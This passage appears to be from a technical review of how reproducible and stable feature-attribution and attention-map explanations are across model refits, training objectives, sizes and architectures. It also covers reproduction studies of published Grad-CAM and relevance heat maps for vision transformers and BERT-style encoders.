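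Researchers disagree about what to conclude when explanations differ between refits of a model. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) assumes that accurate models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint rely on comparable features, so a reliable explanation method should highlight the same parts of a recording in all of them. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) likewise treats different feature rankings for two models with identical predictions as a failure of the method. Both papers rely on the assumption, discussed earlier, that models with the same predictions arrive at them in the same way. Deleting the highlighted words from each refit's input would help test this assumption.

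### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. The models' accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. To exclude poor models, they also selected groups of 100 whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and they generated explanations only for texts that every model classified the same way.

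They used the 2020 relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues, so their results don't measure the stability of raw attention weights. The two may not be interchangeable, since *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* found that changing the explanation method reversed the stability ranking of three convolutional networks tested on chest X-rays.

For two short news texts, the correlation between explanations from different CamemBERT models was only 0.15 and 0.39, where identical explanations would score 1 and random ones 0. Restricting the comparison to the 100 most accurate models barely changed the correlations (0.15 and 0.42), so a few badly trained models did not cause the low values. Two texts are too few to estimate a typical value, but they show that stability can vary a lot from text to text.

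The maps also supported different interpretations. For one article about a parliamentary motion, the models with seeds 1 and 2 emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the model with seed 3 emphasised nouns such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". A reader who saw only one map might conclude that the classifier relies on sentence structure or, if the map came from seed 3, on political content.

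A later experiment by the same research group helps to locate the source of the variation. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) repeated the training with all of CamemBERT's pretrained layers frozen, so that only the classification head could learn, and the explanations became far more stable. Across the 100 frozen models, only ten different words of a 51-word text ever ranked among the seven highest-scoring, while across the fully fine-tuned models most of the text did.

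In the frozen models, the attention weights for a given text are the same for every seed. Raw attention and rollout maps would therefore be perfectly reproducible, and whatever variation remains in the relevance maps must come from the classification head. Most of the instability in the fully fine-tuned models must then come from changes to the pretrained layers, though the experiment can't separate changes in attention from changes in the values or the feed-forward networks. The stability of raw attention in the frozen models isn't evidence that it is faithful, because the map would stay the same even if two classification heads used the class token's vector in different ways.

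### When the task leaves only one clue

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested whether the instability depends on the task. They fine-tuned 200 models for each dataset, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. They again kept only models of similar accuracy and texts on which those models all agreed. They too used relevance propagation rather than raw attention.

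The simplest task used ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James", and the name alone determined the class. All the selected models reached 100 per cent accuracy, and their explanations were almost identical, with high relevance given only to the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training made the explanations slightly less stable, and the difference was significant for nearly every text. These results are good evidence that the method doesn't produce large random differences by itself, at least when the models have only one word to rely on.

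They then replaced "James" with a random word, so the absence of "John" defined the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but the stability score fell to around 0.7 for sentences without "John". A map of the words in the text can't highlight a missing word, so its scores fall on words that don't decide the class. The scores still weren't random, since words near the beginning, the end and the replaced name tended to get more relevance. That pattern is fairly reproducible, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the reason behind the classification.

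Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks and found that explanations were more stable for sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and number theory than for separating French news from opinion. They suggest that the two fields have more distinctive vocabularies, whereas recognising opinion depends more on relations between words. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in language, pretrained model and average length (148 versus 339 tokens), any of which could contribute.

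Coarser explanations may be easier to reproduce. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens, using methods not based on attention, and compared pairs of models with different initial weights. In 53 per cent of cases, the top quarter of sentences was identical in both. Sentence scores were usually more stable than token scores, though some models, datasets and explanation methods gave the opposite result. Some of this stability comes from the loss of detail, since a sentence can keep its rank even if one model relies on its adjective and the other on its verb.

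### What an average map gains and hides

With a hundred different explanations of one prediction, an obvious remedy is to average them. Loncour and colleagues' stability score is based on such an average. If $a_s$ lists the relevance of each word according to model $s$, and there are $m$ models, the score is

$$\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m}\text{corr}\Big(a_s,\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t\neq s}a_t\Big)$$

Each map is compared with the mean of all the others. This gives higher correlations than comparing maps in pairs because the mean contains less random variation. If the maps vary independently around a common pattern and $m$ is large, the correlation with the mean is roughly the square root of the correlation between two maps. The 0.15 and 0.39 from the 2024 experiment would then become about 0.39 and 0.62, and the 0.7 for sentences without "John" would correspond to about 0.5 between two individual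 models. Comparing these studies without converting the figures would overstate how much stability differs between them.

Averaging a word's score over many refits helps show what a training procedure tends to produce. If each refit adds independent random variation to the score, averaging 100 refits reduces that variation to a tenth of what it is in a single refit. If a word still stands out after averaging, a single random seed is unlikely to be the reason.

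Averaging attention weights over refits can produce a pattern that none of the refits has. Suppose that, for a negative review, half of the refits give "dull" a weight of 0.8, "lifeless" 0.1 and "film" 0.1, and the other half swap the weights of "dull" and "lifeless". The average is 0.45 for each adjective and 0.1 for "film". It would be the same if every refit gave the words those average weights.

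The stability score distinguishes these two cases. It is 1 when every refit uses both adjectives and about 0.5 when the refits split into two groups. But a score of 0.5 doesn't prove there are two groups, because random scatter around a single pattern can also produce it. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* therefore recommends using the correlation to compare texts or training methods, and box plots of each word's scores to examine a single text. Box plots would show that the scores for "dull" and "lifeless" vary widely, but not that one is high whenever the other is low, because they treat each word separately. Grouping similar maps before averaging would show that relationship.

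Bogaert and colleagues imagine an automated legal judgment that comes with many different explanations, all from models of equal accuracy. Showing the defendant one explanation would be partly arbitrary, because a model trained with another random seed might have produced a different one. Averaging the explanations would be less arbitrary, but if only one model made the decision, the defendant needs to know what that model relied on.

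## How explanations change with model size, training objective and architecture

Researchers checking a finding on a second model usually download another published model rather than retrain the original. The two models may differ in training objective, size, architecture and data, and any of these could be the cause if the attention map changes. Some studies of vision transformers hold most of these factors fixed and show that training objective and model size can each move attention on or off the object in a picture.

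### Training objective

*Teaching Matters* compared six models layer by layer. All six are base-size vision transformers with 12 layers of 12 heads, and they differ in how they learned:

- A supervised model learned from labels, and CLIP learned to match images with their captions.
- DINO and MoCo learned to recognise differently cropped and coloured versions of the same image.
- MAE and BEiT learned to fill in hidden patches.

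The study averaged the class token's attention over 5,000 photographs. In layers 7 to 12 of DINO and MoCo, the average was a blob in the centre, because the heads attend to the main object and photographers tend to centre it. MAE and BEiT produced more varied maps, perhaps because they must reconstruct every part of the image. In the supervised model and CLIP, attention concentrated on a few scattered positions that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent connection to the scene. These positions may be the high-norm background patches that Darcet and colleagues later described.

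*Teaching Matters* measured how well attention matches objects by comparing the patches that made up 60 per cent of the class token's attention with the object's true outline, using the best head in each layer. The overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six models, then fell in the supervised model and CLIP, so a map from layer 5 of these two models outlines the object better than one from layer 12. Yet their vectors kept improving through the same layers. When each image was classified by its most similar training images, the supervised model's last layer gave the best accuracy of the six, 83.8 per cent, against 76.1 for DINO. A late map that misses the object therefore doesn't show that the model has ignored it, since earlier layers may already have collected the information used for classification.

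The study also asked which layer's vectors worked best for several tasks:

| Model | Matching points between images | Tracking objects in video | Classifying images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| CLIP | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| DINO | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| MoCo | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| MAE | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| BEiT | 8 | 9 | 8 |

BEiT's last layers turn its internal representation into predictions about the hidden patches. MAE makes these predictions with a separate network, which its developers discard after training. Layer 12 therefore has a different function in the two models, although both have 12 layers and learned by reconstruction.

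The six models also learned from different images, so the objective may not explain every difference. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison between DeiT, trained with labels, and DINO, using models with the same architecture, patch size and training images. It averages the last layer's attention over heads, then measures what share of the attention falls inside a box around the object and how often the peak does. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, DeiT put 39.4 per cent of its attention inside the box and DINO put 68.9 per cent. The peak was inside the box in 15.7 per cent of images for DeiT and 93.9 per cent for DINO. This is strong evidence that the objective alone can move the peak from the bird to the background.

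Attention also differs between models trained with different label-free objectives. Among base-size models trained on the same images, DINO and its relative iBOT put about 64 per cent of their attention on the bird, compared with 47 per cent for MAE. MAE's attention still peaked on the bird in 88 per cent of images, so it covers more of the scene but is usually strongest on the main object. *Teaching Matters* found MAE's maps about as good as DINO's, but it used the best head in each layer instead of the average.

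Training data can matter as much as the objective. Rammohan and colleagues compared two large CLIP-type models with the same architecture and objective but different training sets of captioned images. The explanation peaked on the bird in 81.5 per cent of pictures for one model and 17.2 per cent for the other. A statement such as "CLIP attends to the background" therefore needs to specify which released weights it describes.

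### Model size

One might expect a larger model to find objects more reliably. Rammohan and colleagues found the opposite in the last-layer attention of all five families of self-supervised models they tested. Their results for DINOv2, in the version with registers, are typical:

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Attention on the bird | Peak on the bird | Attention on the object, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
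| ViT-S | 12 | 21 million | 82.0% | 94.7% | 74.5% |
| ViT-B | 12 | 86 million | 76.4% | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| ViT-L | 24 | 300 million | 65.0% | 82.3% | 67.8% |
| ViT-G | 40 | 1.1 billion | 60.8% | 81.9% | 67.6% |

In DINOv3, attention on the bird fell from 76.7 to 57.7 per cent as the number of parameters grew 320-fold. The decline wasn't steady on ImageNet, where the base-size DINOv3 model did best, and it didn't extend to OpenCLIP, where the smallest model did worst. The decline therefore applies to self-supervised training and may not hold for vision transformers in general.

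Extra depth can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-S and ViT-B both have 12 layers. ViT-B has twice as many heads, and averaging over more heads could blur the map. Rammohan and colleagues tried other ways of merging heads. The resulting maps were more concentrated but no more useful for finding the object, because the attention had concentrated on other things.

In the two largest DINOv2 models, much of the loss happens in the late layers. Attention on the bird peaks at layer 21 of 24 in ViT-L and layer 32 of 40 in ViT-G, then falls by 12 or 13 percentage points before the output. Over the same layers of ViT-G, the class token's attention to registers rises from 41 to 55 per cent, and its attention to patches falls from 57 to 40 per cent.

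ViT-G's localization score of 60.8 per cent is higher than the 40 per cent of attention that reaches any patch, so the score must be a share of patch attention alone. The shift to registers therefore doesn't lower the score directly, and the attention that remains on the patches has also moved away from the bird. Without registers, the gap between ViT-S and ViT-G on Waterbirds grows from 21 to 37 points, and the attention peak in the large models' last layers misses the object in more than 80 per cent of images.

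Reading ViT-G at its best layer would raise its score to about 74 per cent, still below ViT-S at 82. The choice of layer accounts for roughly 13 of the 21 points between them. Patch size also affects the score, so comparisons between model sizes should hold it fixed. In the original DINO, using 8-pixel instead of 16-pixel patches raised the small model's score from 68.9 to 75.7 per cent.

Rammohan and colleagues applied this finding by cropping images around the small model's attention peaks and passing the crops to ViT-G. They then trained a classifier on the resulting vectors. Its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background in Waterbirds was 94.4 per cent with crops chosen by ViT-S, 89.9 per cent with crops chosen by ViT-G and 92.8 per cent with the whole image. The small model's map is evidently a better guide to where the bird is.

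In these experiments one model chose the crops and another described them, so the map explained neither model's decision. The results therefore don't show that the small model's map is more faithful. If ViT-G recognises a bird partly from information stored outside the bird's own patches, a faithful map of ViT-G should score worse on this measure.

### Fine-tuning

A model's attention may change again when researchers train it for a particular task. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, tested this on a base-size ViT that had already learned from ImageNet. They trained one copy in full. In the other they froze everything except the classification head and the class token's starting vector. (That vector helps determine what the class token attends to, so even the frozen copy's attention could shift slightly.)

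They explained both copies with relevance propagation, not raw attention, and compared the maps with eye-tracking records of where people looked. One measure was Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 minus the divergence and here runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Another was the ordinary correlation across pixels. These are the test results:

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Correlation |
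|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | full | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Birds | frozen | 83.7% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Faces | full | 97.9% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Faces | frozen | 70.2% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Chest X-rays | full | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays | frozen | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |

On birds and faces, full training brought the maps closer to human gaze by both similarity and correlation. On X-rays, the frozen model's maps had higher similarity to human gaze but lower correlation with it. Stefani and colleagues take the higher similarity as a sign that keeping pretrained features could give more meaningful explanations of medical images, but the lower correlation makes this doubtful.

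A nearly flat map can produce this combination. Suppose people spend 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of their time on four regions of an image. A map with weights of 0.24, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.24 has a similarity of 0.96 to their gaze but a correlation of 0. A map that puts 0.94 on the most-viewed region and 0.02 on each of the others has a similarity of only 0.73 but a correlation of 0.77. The frozen model's X-ray maps may have been more spread out. The X-ray gaze records also came from a single radiologist, and agreement with gaze tests plausibility in any case.

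The pretraining objective can still affect a model's explanations after the model learns a medical task. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), Barekatain and Glocker compared classifiers based on ViT, DeiT, DINO and Swin, which restricts attention to small windows. The classifiers sorted blood cells into eight types and breast ultrasound images into normal, benign and malignant, all with high accuracy. Barekatain and Glocker explained the predictions with Grad-CAM and with a version of rollout that weights attention by gradients, then ran deletion and insertion tests on the explanations.

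DINO with Grad-CAM scored best on both datasets, and gradient-weighted rollout gave more scattered maps. Even when DINO misclassified a cell, Grad-CAM highlighted features of its shape that could plausibly have misled the model. DINO's advantage therefore extends beyond finding objects to tests that involve the model's output.

However, deletion and insertion scores are easier to compare between methods than between models. One classifier may stay confident with half the image missing while another does not, which changes their scores even if their maps rank the patches equally well. The result for Grad-CAM against rollout is therefore more reliable than the result for DINO against the other models. Scoring a random ranking of patches on each model would give a baseline for comparing them.

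*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* repeated its grammar test after fine-tuning BERT on about 2,100 similar sentences. The model's accuracy rose from 96 to 99 per cent, but raw attention still did worse than random scores at identifying the word that determines the answer. Training a model to rely on particular words evidently doesn't guarantee that its raw attention will identify them.

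### Architecture

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of architectures. It applies 13 explanation methods to eight image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The classifiers are a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a standard transformer (ViT-B/16) and six newer designs, which restrict attention to windows, shrink the image grid between layers, mix in convolutions or replace softmax with linear attention.

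The benchmark reports several measures for each map. Two of them matter most for attention rollout:

- **The Pointing Game** checks whether the single highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. The score is the share of images where it does. The boxes cover 59 per cent of the image on average, so a pixel chosen at random scores about 0.6 (0.61 in the benchmark's own trial).
- **Max-Sensitivity** adds small disturbances to an image, recomputes the map each time and records the largest change. Leaving out any scaling, it is $\max_\delta \|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|$, where $E(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $\delta$ is the disturbance. Lower values mean a more stable map. The benchmark tried three disturbances per image.

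These are some of the results for ViT-B/16. RISE is a method that hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately:

| Method | Pointing Game | Max-Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 17.176 |
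| Random point | 0.61 | – |

Rollout was by far the most stable method but barely beat a random point at finding the object. With 1,000 images, a score near 0.6 has a sampling error of about 0.015, so Rollout's lead of 0.03 is only about twice that error. Its maps were also nearly flat, and a method that returned the same uniform map for every image would have a perfect Max-Sensitivity of 0.

Grad-CAM++ is unstable for a different reason. It computes its weights from a ratio of higher-order derivatives whose denominator can come close to zero. In a rerun on 100 images, its median Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 2.0 but one image reached 523, so a few extreme cases dominate the average in the table. On Swin, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as ordinary Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to window attention, which lets fewer positions contribute to the unstable term.

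Nishankar and colleagues could run rollout on only one of the eight classifiers, ViT-B/16. Rollout reads the class token's row of attention weights, and the six newer transformers have no class token that attends to the whole image. They also reported AttnLRP only for ViT-B/16, because its published rules cover standard attention but not the newer kinds. The benchmark therefore does not test whether either method gives similar results across architectures.

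The remaining methods ranked differently by Pointing Game score from one classifier to another. Across all pairs of classifiers, the average Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger of two linear-attention models. Grad-CAM, for example, scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on that linear-attention model, which is worse than choosing a point at random.

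The figure of 0.35 probably understates how well rankings transfer, for two reasons. Eight of the eleven methods that ran on ResNet-50 scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so tiny differences decide most of their ranks. Also, all 33 published scores for three of the eight classifiers are even hundredths, such as 0.88 and 0.92, which would be expected if they were based on 50 images but almost certainly wouldn't happen with 1,000. If those scores come from 50 images, a score of 0.90 has a sampling error of about 0.04, and many of the ranks are close to arbitrary. Grad-CAM's drop from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large to explain this way.

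A high Pointing Game score is also weak evidence about the rest of the map. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin, but only 51 per cent of its map lay within the object's outline, compared with 18 per cent for an even map. If the boxes in Rammohan and colleagues' ImageNet results are similarly large, spreading attention evenly would put about 59 per cent of it on the object. DINOv2's 67.6 to 74.5 per cent would then be a modest improvement, and DeiT's 44.2 per cent would mean that it attends to the background more than an even map does.

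The benchmark can't show which maps are faithful. For each image, its main faithfulness measure blanks out 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each under half a per cent of the image, and correlates the sets' total importance with the change in the output. All the average scores were close to zero. The scores for single images varied around those averages by 0.22 to 0.25, about as much as correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would ($1/\sqrt{19}\approx0.23$).

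The comparison by Nishankar and colleagues also cannot separate architecture from capacity, as they acknowledge. The eight classifiers range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and no two architectures appear at the same series of sizes. Size seems to matter within one design, the linear-attention model, where Grad-CAM scored 0.70 with 9 million parameters and 0.55 with 24 million. The classifiers also used publicly released weights, so their training may differ too. Isolating architecture would require training several designs at matched sizes with the same data and settings.

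The same explanation method can also involve different calculations for different models. For ViT-B/16, the benchmark applied Grad-CAM to the input of the last layer, because the final patch vectors receive no gradient. For the other models, it used the final grid, which has only 7 × 7 positions in several of the newer designs. Stefani and colleagues used a different method for each model, Grad-CAM for ResNet-50 and relevance propagation for ViT. The correlation between the two models' maps was 0.74 on birds and 0.22 on chest X-rays. The difference in methods could explain some of the disagreement, but it is harder to explain the gap between birds and X-rays that way.

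### Language models

There is much less evidence for language models. A good experiment would train an encoder, which reads text in both directions, and a decoder, which reads left to right, at the same size and on the same data, then compare their attention maps for the same sentences. Published encoders and decoders usually differ in size, data and objective as well as in the attention mask.

The attention mask alone guarantees some differences between encoder and decoder explanations. In "the film is dull", "film" can attend to "dull" in an encoder but not in a decoder. A classifier built on a decoder also usually predicts from the last token instead of a class token, so the explanation uses a different row of the attention matrix.

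Encoder-decoder models, which many translation and summarization systems use, complicate the comparison further. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that these models also have cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. "The model's attention" could therefore mean attention within the input, within the output or from output to input. The survey describes studies of particular uses of cross-attention. In one, attention heads in the decoder's first layer show when the model is copying a fact from its input word for word. In another, masking heads reveals which ones select content for a summary. Neither study compares the same explanation across types of model.

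Comparisons among encoders are easier to control. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* ran its tests on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three encoders trained differently, before and after fine-tuning. This design can show whether one explanation method beats another in all three models, but it doesn't measure whether the models give the same map for the same sentence. Neely and colleagues didn't measure this either, because they compared DistilBERT with a recurrent network and not with the full BERT.

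Even that direct comparison would need a rule for words that the models split differently. Suppose one model keeps "lifeless" as a single token and another splits it into "life" and "less", with weights of 0.10 and 0.20. If "dull" has a weight of 0.25 in the second model, adding the pieces ranks "lifeless" first at 0.30, while averaging them gives "lifeless" 0.15 and ranks "dull" first. Adding is better for attention weights because it keeps their total at 1, but a study has to apply the same rule to every model.

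### Which layers correspond

Comparing models of different depth also requires deciding which layers to compare. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way through a 12-layer model but a fifth of the way through a 40-layer model. The last layer is always next to the output, but its vectors have gone through 12 rounds of mixing in the first model and 40 in the second.

Researchers usually compare layers across models of different depths by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 8 of 12 then corresponds to layer 16 of 24. This assumes that deeper and shallower models go through the same stages in the same order, and that each stage takes up the same fraction of the layers.

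The stretching is probably uneven. By Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements, each attention block mixes in less from other tokens in BERT-large, with 24 layers, than in BERT-base, with 12 (about 15 against 18.8 per cent). If every layer mixed at the average rate, a position would keep these shares of its own content:

| After layer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 38% |
| 12 | 8% | 14% |
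| 24 | – | 2% |

Matching by layer number pairs 8 per cent in BERT-base with 14 per cent in BERT-large at layer 12. Matching by relative depth is worse, pairing 29 per cent with 14 per cent halfway through and 8 per cent with 2 per cent at the end. By this rough measure, BERT-base's last layer is closest to about layer 15 of BERT-large. The exact number isn't reliable because real layers don't all mix at the same rate, but the example shows that neither rule aligns the two models.

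Vision transformers show a similar mismatch. In DINOv2 with registers, attention on the object peaks at the final layer in ViT-S and ViT-B, but at 88 per cent of the depth in ViT-L and 80 per cent in ViT-G. The largest models seem to have a final stage that the small ones lack, and scaling layer positions by a constant factor cannot account for an added stage. The best layer also differs among the six 12-layer models in *Teaching Matters*, so equal depth does not ensure a match. Rules such as Mehri and colleagues' choice to start from the middle layer have the same problem. That choice worked in the models they tested but may select a different stage in others.

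A more defensible approach is to match layers by something measured. Rammohan and colleagues chose the layer that put the most attention on objects in ImageNet and then used it on five other datasets. In 60 cases this was not the last layer. The choice improved the result in 40 of them, worsened it in 19 and made no difference in one. In the largest MAE model, reading layer 19 instead of layer 32 raised accuracy on the worst-performing group or class by more than 20 points on two datasets. (The paper calls these blocks 18 and 31, which implies that it counts from 0. If it counts the same way throughout, ViT-G's best layer is 33 and not 32.)

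If researchers choose a layer by how well it finds objects, the resulting map is no longer independent evidence that the model attends to objects, because the selection favoured maps that look that way. To explain a decision, they could instead use a deletion test on separate images to choose the layer, and report how the map changes in adjacent layers.

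## Why published attention maps are hard to reproduce

To reproduce a published heat map, a researcher needs the exact trained weights, the layer, the rule for merging heads and the plotting settings. Papers often leave some of these out. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, had this problem when they tried to reproduce a 2022 paper by Wang and Wang on explaining why a classifier prefers one class to another. They largely matched the paper's numbers but could not make its heat maps look the same.

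### Numbers that matched and pictures that did not

Wang and Wang start with a saliency map for one class and subtract the maps for the competing classes, weighting each by how strongly the model favours it. For simple gradients, this amounts to explaining the class's probability $p_t$ (after the softmax) instead of its score $y_t$ (before it):

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x}=p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x}-\sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x}\Big)$$

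A paper that says only that it explains "the model's output" therefore leaves open two different maps.

Eriksson and colleagues mostly reproduced the numerical results. In one test, they trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, to recognise birds and picked images with two plausible classes. They then kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as evidence for the top class. This raised that class's share of the two classes' combined probability from 0.71 to 0.75 with the ordinary map and to 0.86 with the contrastive one, much as in the original study.

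To get this far, Eriksson and colleagues needed information from outside the original paper. The paper did not mention that its VGG-16 used batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, and they learned this only from code they found online. For another experiment, the paper gave a limit of 0.001 on how much each pixel could change, but Wang and Wang told them that the real value was 0.003. An equation in the same experiment also contained errors.

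The reproduced heat maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the plotting method, which the original paper did not describe. They also trained their own copy of the network and used different photographs, so there are other possible causes, but plotting could easily have this effect. Suppose five patches score −3, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1 on a scale from blue through white to red. If white stands for zero, four patches are blue and one is red. If the software instead stretches the colours from the lowest score to the highest, white stands for −1, and four patches are red.

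Another method, FullGrad, produced maps with only negative values before normalization. The normalized maps had red and blue regions like the other methods' maps, but red meant only "less negative than the rest".

### Selected examples from a transformer

Eriksson and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, after fine-tuning it on photographs of food. Most of the maps had no apparent relation to the image. The researchers show a few good examples and state that they are rare. These examples come from attention layers 8 and 10, which the researchers chose because those layers gave coherent maps for those images.

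These examples show that the method can produce a sensible-looking map, but not how often it does or which layer to use for the next photograph. Choosing the layer after seeing the maps also makes lucky results likely. If each of 12 layers independently had a 10 per cent chance of highlighting the food by accident, at least one layer would do so in 72 per cent of images.

Reproducing even the good examples would require some guessing. The paper does not say whether it numbers layers from 0 or 1. It also describes the map as 16 × 16, but this model's patches form a 14 × 14 grid, so the 16 may be the width of a patch in pixels rather than the number of patches per side.

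Gradient-weighted rollout, which combines all the layers, looked much better. In a picture with both noodles and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, which a map that ignored the class could not do. But Eriksson and colleagues judged these maps by eye and did not run their blurring test on the transformer, so the result supports the plausibility of the maps more than their faithfulness.

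### More than a hundred maps with one name

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, checked how researchers report such maps. They read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer, and recorded what each paper cited for its method:

| Source cited for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
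| A transformer-specific method that the paper used, or its own justification | 26 | 15% |
| Transformer-specific work, without saying that the paper used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only a software repository, pytorch-grad-cam | 17 | 10% |
| None | 13 | 7% |

The papers came from the open-access archive of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal *IEEE Access*, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Wall and colleagues did not try to recompute the maps, and a paper with poor citations might still have released working code. Even a good citation does not guarantee a complete description. The 26 better-documented papers relied on 13 methods, and five of these did not specify exactly where in the transformer they took their values.

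The location matters because a transformer has no single equivalent of a convolutional feature map. Wall and colleagues list six places in each layer from which Grad-CAM could take its values:

- the token vectors after the layer's first normalization
- the attention weights
- the output of each head
- the token vectors after the second normalization
- the output of the feed-forward network
- the residual stream at the end of the layer

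At each of the six places in a layer, a researcher can weight the values by either the class token's gradient or the average gradient over the patches. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so this gives 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 maps, and the raw attention of each layer adds another 12.

Wall and colleagues plotted these maps for one photograph of a terrier, which the model classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the maps that highlighted the dog. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer, where some were nearly blank because the classifier uses only the class token. "We applied Grad-CAM to ViT-B/16" is therefore too little information to identify a map, although one photograph can't establish which choice is best.

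An author can publish a misleading attention map without intending to. Suppose that, for a photo of a dog on grass, the last layer gives a blank map and layer 10 highlights the grass. The author assumes the code is wrong and tries layer 8, which highlights the dog, then stops because the result looks right. If layer 10 had highlighted the dog, the author would have had no reason to try another layer. Readers see only the map from layer 8 and can't tell that the other layers gave different ones.

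A paper that names the layer and the location may still leave out the order of operations. With several heads, the code can set negative values to zero before or after summing the heads, and the order can change how patches rank. For example, two heads might give one patch 3 and −2 and another patch 1.5 and 0. Summing first gives 1 and 1.5, so the second patch ranks higher. Setting negatives to zero first gives 3 and 1.5, so the first patch ranks higher.

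Models that combine images with text require further choices, such as which word of the caption to explain. Of the 175 papers, 54 study such models.

Most of the papers (77 per cent) used the maps only as illustrations. Another 13 per cent used them as part of a larger method, for example to produce a first outline of an object for a segmentation system. In those papers, an unreported choice can change the measured results as well as the maps.

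These findings apply only partly to attention-based explanations. The attention weights themselves are the feature map at only one of the six locations, and 7 of the 13 distinct methods worked with attention weights. Raw attention and rollout involve fewer choices because they need no gradient or target class. Researchers who use them still have to report which layers they used, how they merged the heads, how they treated the class token and, for rollout, what share they gave to the residual stream.

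### A reproduction with uneven results

A paper's comparison figures can be impossible to reproduce even when its main result holds up. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues on protecting explanations from adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to mislead the model. Hu and colleagues' method, denoised diffusion smoothing, adds random noise to the image, removes it with a separate image-generating model and then runs the transformer on the cleaned image.

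Kurek and colleagues attacked 4,276 ImageNet images whose object outlines were known and turned each explanation into a mask. They also ran deletion tests on a sample of 4,000 images and recreated the example heat maps. The table gives the Jaccard score (in per cent), averaged over object and background, for the original study and the reproduction. The last two columns show scores for the same images without an attack, from two versions of the code. "Transformer Attribution" is the 2020 relevance method of Chefer and colleagues.

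| Method | Original, attacked | Reproduction, attacked | No attack, Hu's demo code | No attack, Chefer's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 54 | 43 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 56 | 52 | 59.9 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 58 | 42 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Relevance propagation | 60 | 40 | 40.7 | 32.7 |
| Transformer Attribution | 62 | 52 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Transformer Attribution with smoothing | 65 | 58 | – | – |

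Kurek and colleagues reproduced the main claim. In their tests, smoothing improved Transformer Attribution under attack by 6 points, compared with 3 in the original, and the deletion tests showed the same general trends. The example heat maps, for which they had a demonstration notebook, were almost identical to the originals.

The scores of the other methods did not match. For raw attention, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, the original scores under attack are well above those Kurek and colleagues measured without an attack, although an attack should normally make explanations worse. Hu and colleagues told them by email that the public code was out of date, but never supplied the newer version. Kurek and colleagues think the newer code may have improved every method, but they can't check this without it.

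They also noticed that the original scores are too regular. On each segmentation measure, Transformer Attribution is exactly 0.03 below the smoothed version, and each of the other methods is 0.02 below the next better one. A second model is always 0.01 better than the first, and a third is 0.02 better. Only 2 of the table's 144 values break the pattern. Measurements of different methods, models and datasets would not normally line up like this, so nobody should rely on these figures until someone can rerun the code behind them.

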